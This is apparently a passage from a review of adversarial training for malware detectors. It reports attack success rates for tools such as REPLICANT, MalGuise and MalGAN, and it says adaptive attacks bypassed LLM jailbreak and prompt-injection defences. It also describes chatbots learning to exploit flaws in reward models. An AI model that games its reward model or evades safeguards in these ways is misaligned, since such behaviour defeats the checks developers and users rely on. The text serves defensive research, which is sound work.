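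McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of the training examples. The greedy attack reuses the same few pieces of code, whereas REPLICANT's examples include every successful variant it finds during training. Many of those come from a half-trained attacker and are probably far from the best attack on that app. If so, this would be a case of weaker examples adding useful coverage. But REPLICANT is also the stronger attack overall, and the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

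One detector, HCC, was a clear exception to the average. After REPLICANT training, the greedy attack still succeeded against it 51.2% of the time, slightly more often than after greedy training.

Edits left out of training were a much harder test for the detectors than an attack left out of training. The researchers repeated the training with only half of the code pieces, then gave the attacker the rest in stages. REPLICANT's success against the detectors trained on it rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. Nearly all the protection had depended on the attacker using pieces that the defender already knew. The defence built on universal edits may be just as fragile, since its tests also used only known pieces of code.

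Text models have a similar gap between kinds of attack. Tamber and colleagues trained a search-reranking model to resist inserted sentences. That attack's success rate fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but character and word edits then worked slightly more often, at 96.2% instead of 94.2%. Training on character and word edits cut their success rate to 75.6% but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on several kinds of attack together lowered both success rates, to 80.8% for the edits and 0.3% for the insertions.

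### Aiming at the defence itself

Knowledge of the defence can make an attack much more successful. PAD-SMA uses a second model alongside its main malware detector. The sigma-binary attack succeeded 3.3% of the time when it targeted only the main detector and 94.6% of the time when it targeted both models. The method and the limits on changing features were the same in both cases, and only the goal of the search differed.

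An attacker can also adapt an attack by changing the filler instructions it inserts. With its standard set, MalGuise succeeded 34% of the time against the original MalConv. Ling and colleagues then limited the tool to the 25 instructions that appeared most often in successful attacks, and its success rate rose to 98% at the same false alarm rate. This required only the results of an earlier attack, so any attacker who can test variants could do the same.

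Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that train the model on known attacks. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most. Models trained on a fixed set of attacks had learned to resist those attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones.

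Despite this result, such training stops people who copy known jailbreaks, and it may force others to spend longer looking for a new one. But a low success rate against a fixed list of prompts is not evidence of robustness to someone who can keep trying.

### Defences that held up

*How to Train your Antivirus* makes the strongest claim of success. The researchers attacked a machine-learning model from the system behind a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports of what a program does in a sandbox, such as the files it opens. A reinforcement-learning attacker changed these reports only in ways that a real program could produce, and the researchers retrained the model on the changed reports. After several rounds, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

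This attacker knew the model, the training data and the features, but could make only changes from a defined list, which the defender used in training. The study excluded attackers who rewrite the malware's source code. The guarantee is therefore limited to a stated set of attacker abilities. Three of the paper's authors later worked on REPLICANT, where adding new pieces of code undid almost all the protection of Android detectors, so the 0% result might not hold under a similar test.

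The attacker in this study had fewer options than a real malware author, while the sigma-binary attacker had more. A realistic success rate probably lies between their results. A defender can narrow the range by listing the edits attackers are known to use and checking how many the training covered.

*CARE* reports success against several attack methods at once, in experiments with 12 detectors and 15 attacks on five datasets of malware, network traffic and spam. Common ways of training on several attacks either give them all equal weight or use the most damaging one each time, and neither protected the detector once the attacker began to adapt. The paper's own method, robust ensemble adversarial training, searches for the mixture of attacks that produces the most robust detector, and it resisted the adaptive attacker.

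The attacker in *CARE* adapted only by changing how it combined existing attacks or examples made on other models. Tramèr and colleagues go further and ask for an attack designed around the particular defence. *CARE* gives good reason to tune the mixture of training attacks, but its test is closer to a search through known methods than to the attack that defeated PAD-SMA.

Tamber and colleagues tested an adversarially trained reward model against a chatbot that keeps adapting to it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores their answers. The chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, so it also learns to exploit any flaws in the reward model. The researchers trained chatbots with eight billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or an adversarially trained one, then had another language model compare their answers. In one such comparison, the chatbot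 trained with the adversarially trained reward model won 46.1% of the time, lost 39.9% of the time and tied the rest. It also drifted less from its original behaviour during training.

The advantage is small, but the attacker kept learning throughout. It was still constrained, because the training penalised the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. The search experiments had no such penalty, so the edited passages could turn into nonsense.

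### Retraining and attacking again

An attacker who retrains can still evade a detector that has been trained on the earlier attack. Hu and Tan (2017) showed this in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. Their tool, MalGAN, is a neural network that learns to add system functions to a malicious program's feature list until the detector labels the program benign. When they retrained the detector on these examples, it caught all of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and the detection rate fell back to zero within one pass through the data. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result.

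The four-feature detector shows how such a cycle can arise and end. After training on attacks that used features 1 and 2, its weights became 0, 0, −2 and −2, and the attacker switched to features 3 and 4. If the defender now trains only on the new attacks, the weights may change to −2, −2, 0 and 0, which would make the original attack work again.

Keeping the attacked examples from every round rules out these solutions one by one and pushes the detector towards evenly spread weights, such as −1 for each feature. The benign program that has all four features then scores −0.5, so it raises no false alarm. Malware B and C score 1 and 0.5 under the best attack with two features, and malware A scores 2.8, so the detector catches all three.

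The tests described above can expose the limits of this solution. An attacker who is allowed to add three features instead of two lowers C to −0.5 and evades the detector. An attacker who discovers a fifth feature with a strongly negative weight also evades it.

REPLICANT's training follows the same principle. Each round trains a new attacker against the current detector and adds its successful examples to those from earlier rounds. As the detectors improved, the attackers needed more training. With a fixed amount, they almost stopped finding new examples after five rounds. When McFadden and colleagues doubled the amount every five rounds, the attackers kept finding new examples through all fifteen. A defender whose attackers stop finding new examples should therefore train them more before concluding that the detector is robust.

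A detector that passes can still lose its robustness later. Malware changes over time, so companies keep updating their detectors with new samples. McFadden and colleagues simulated this over three years, adding 400 newly labelled apps each month. The attackers in this test learned their method once and never adapted. The F1 column gives the average over the whole period, and the last column gives the success rate of the attacker with full knowledge of the model.

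| Training and updates | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training only | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| The same, with new attacked examples in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates removed much of the detector's robustness, even though attackers had done nothing new. Running a round of attacks on the newly collected malware as part of each update prevented most of this loss.

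When the researchers trained a new attacker against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with the 0.1% in the table. Stored adversarial examples are useful as a quick check after an update, but the full test needs an attacker retrained against the updated detector.
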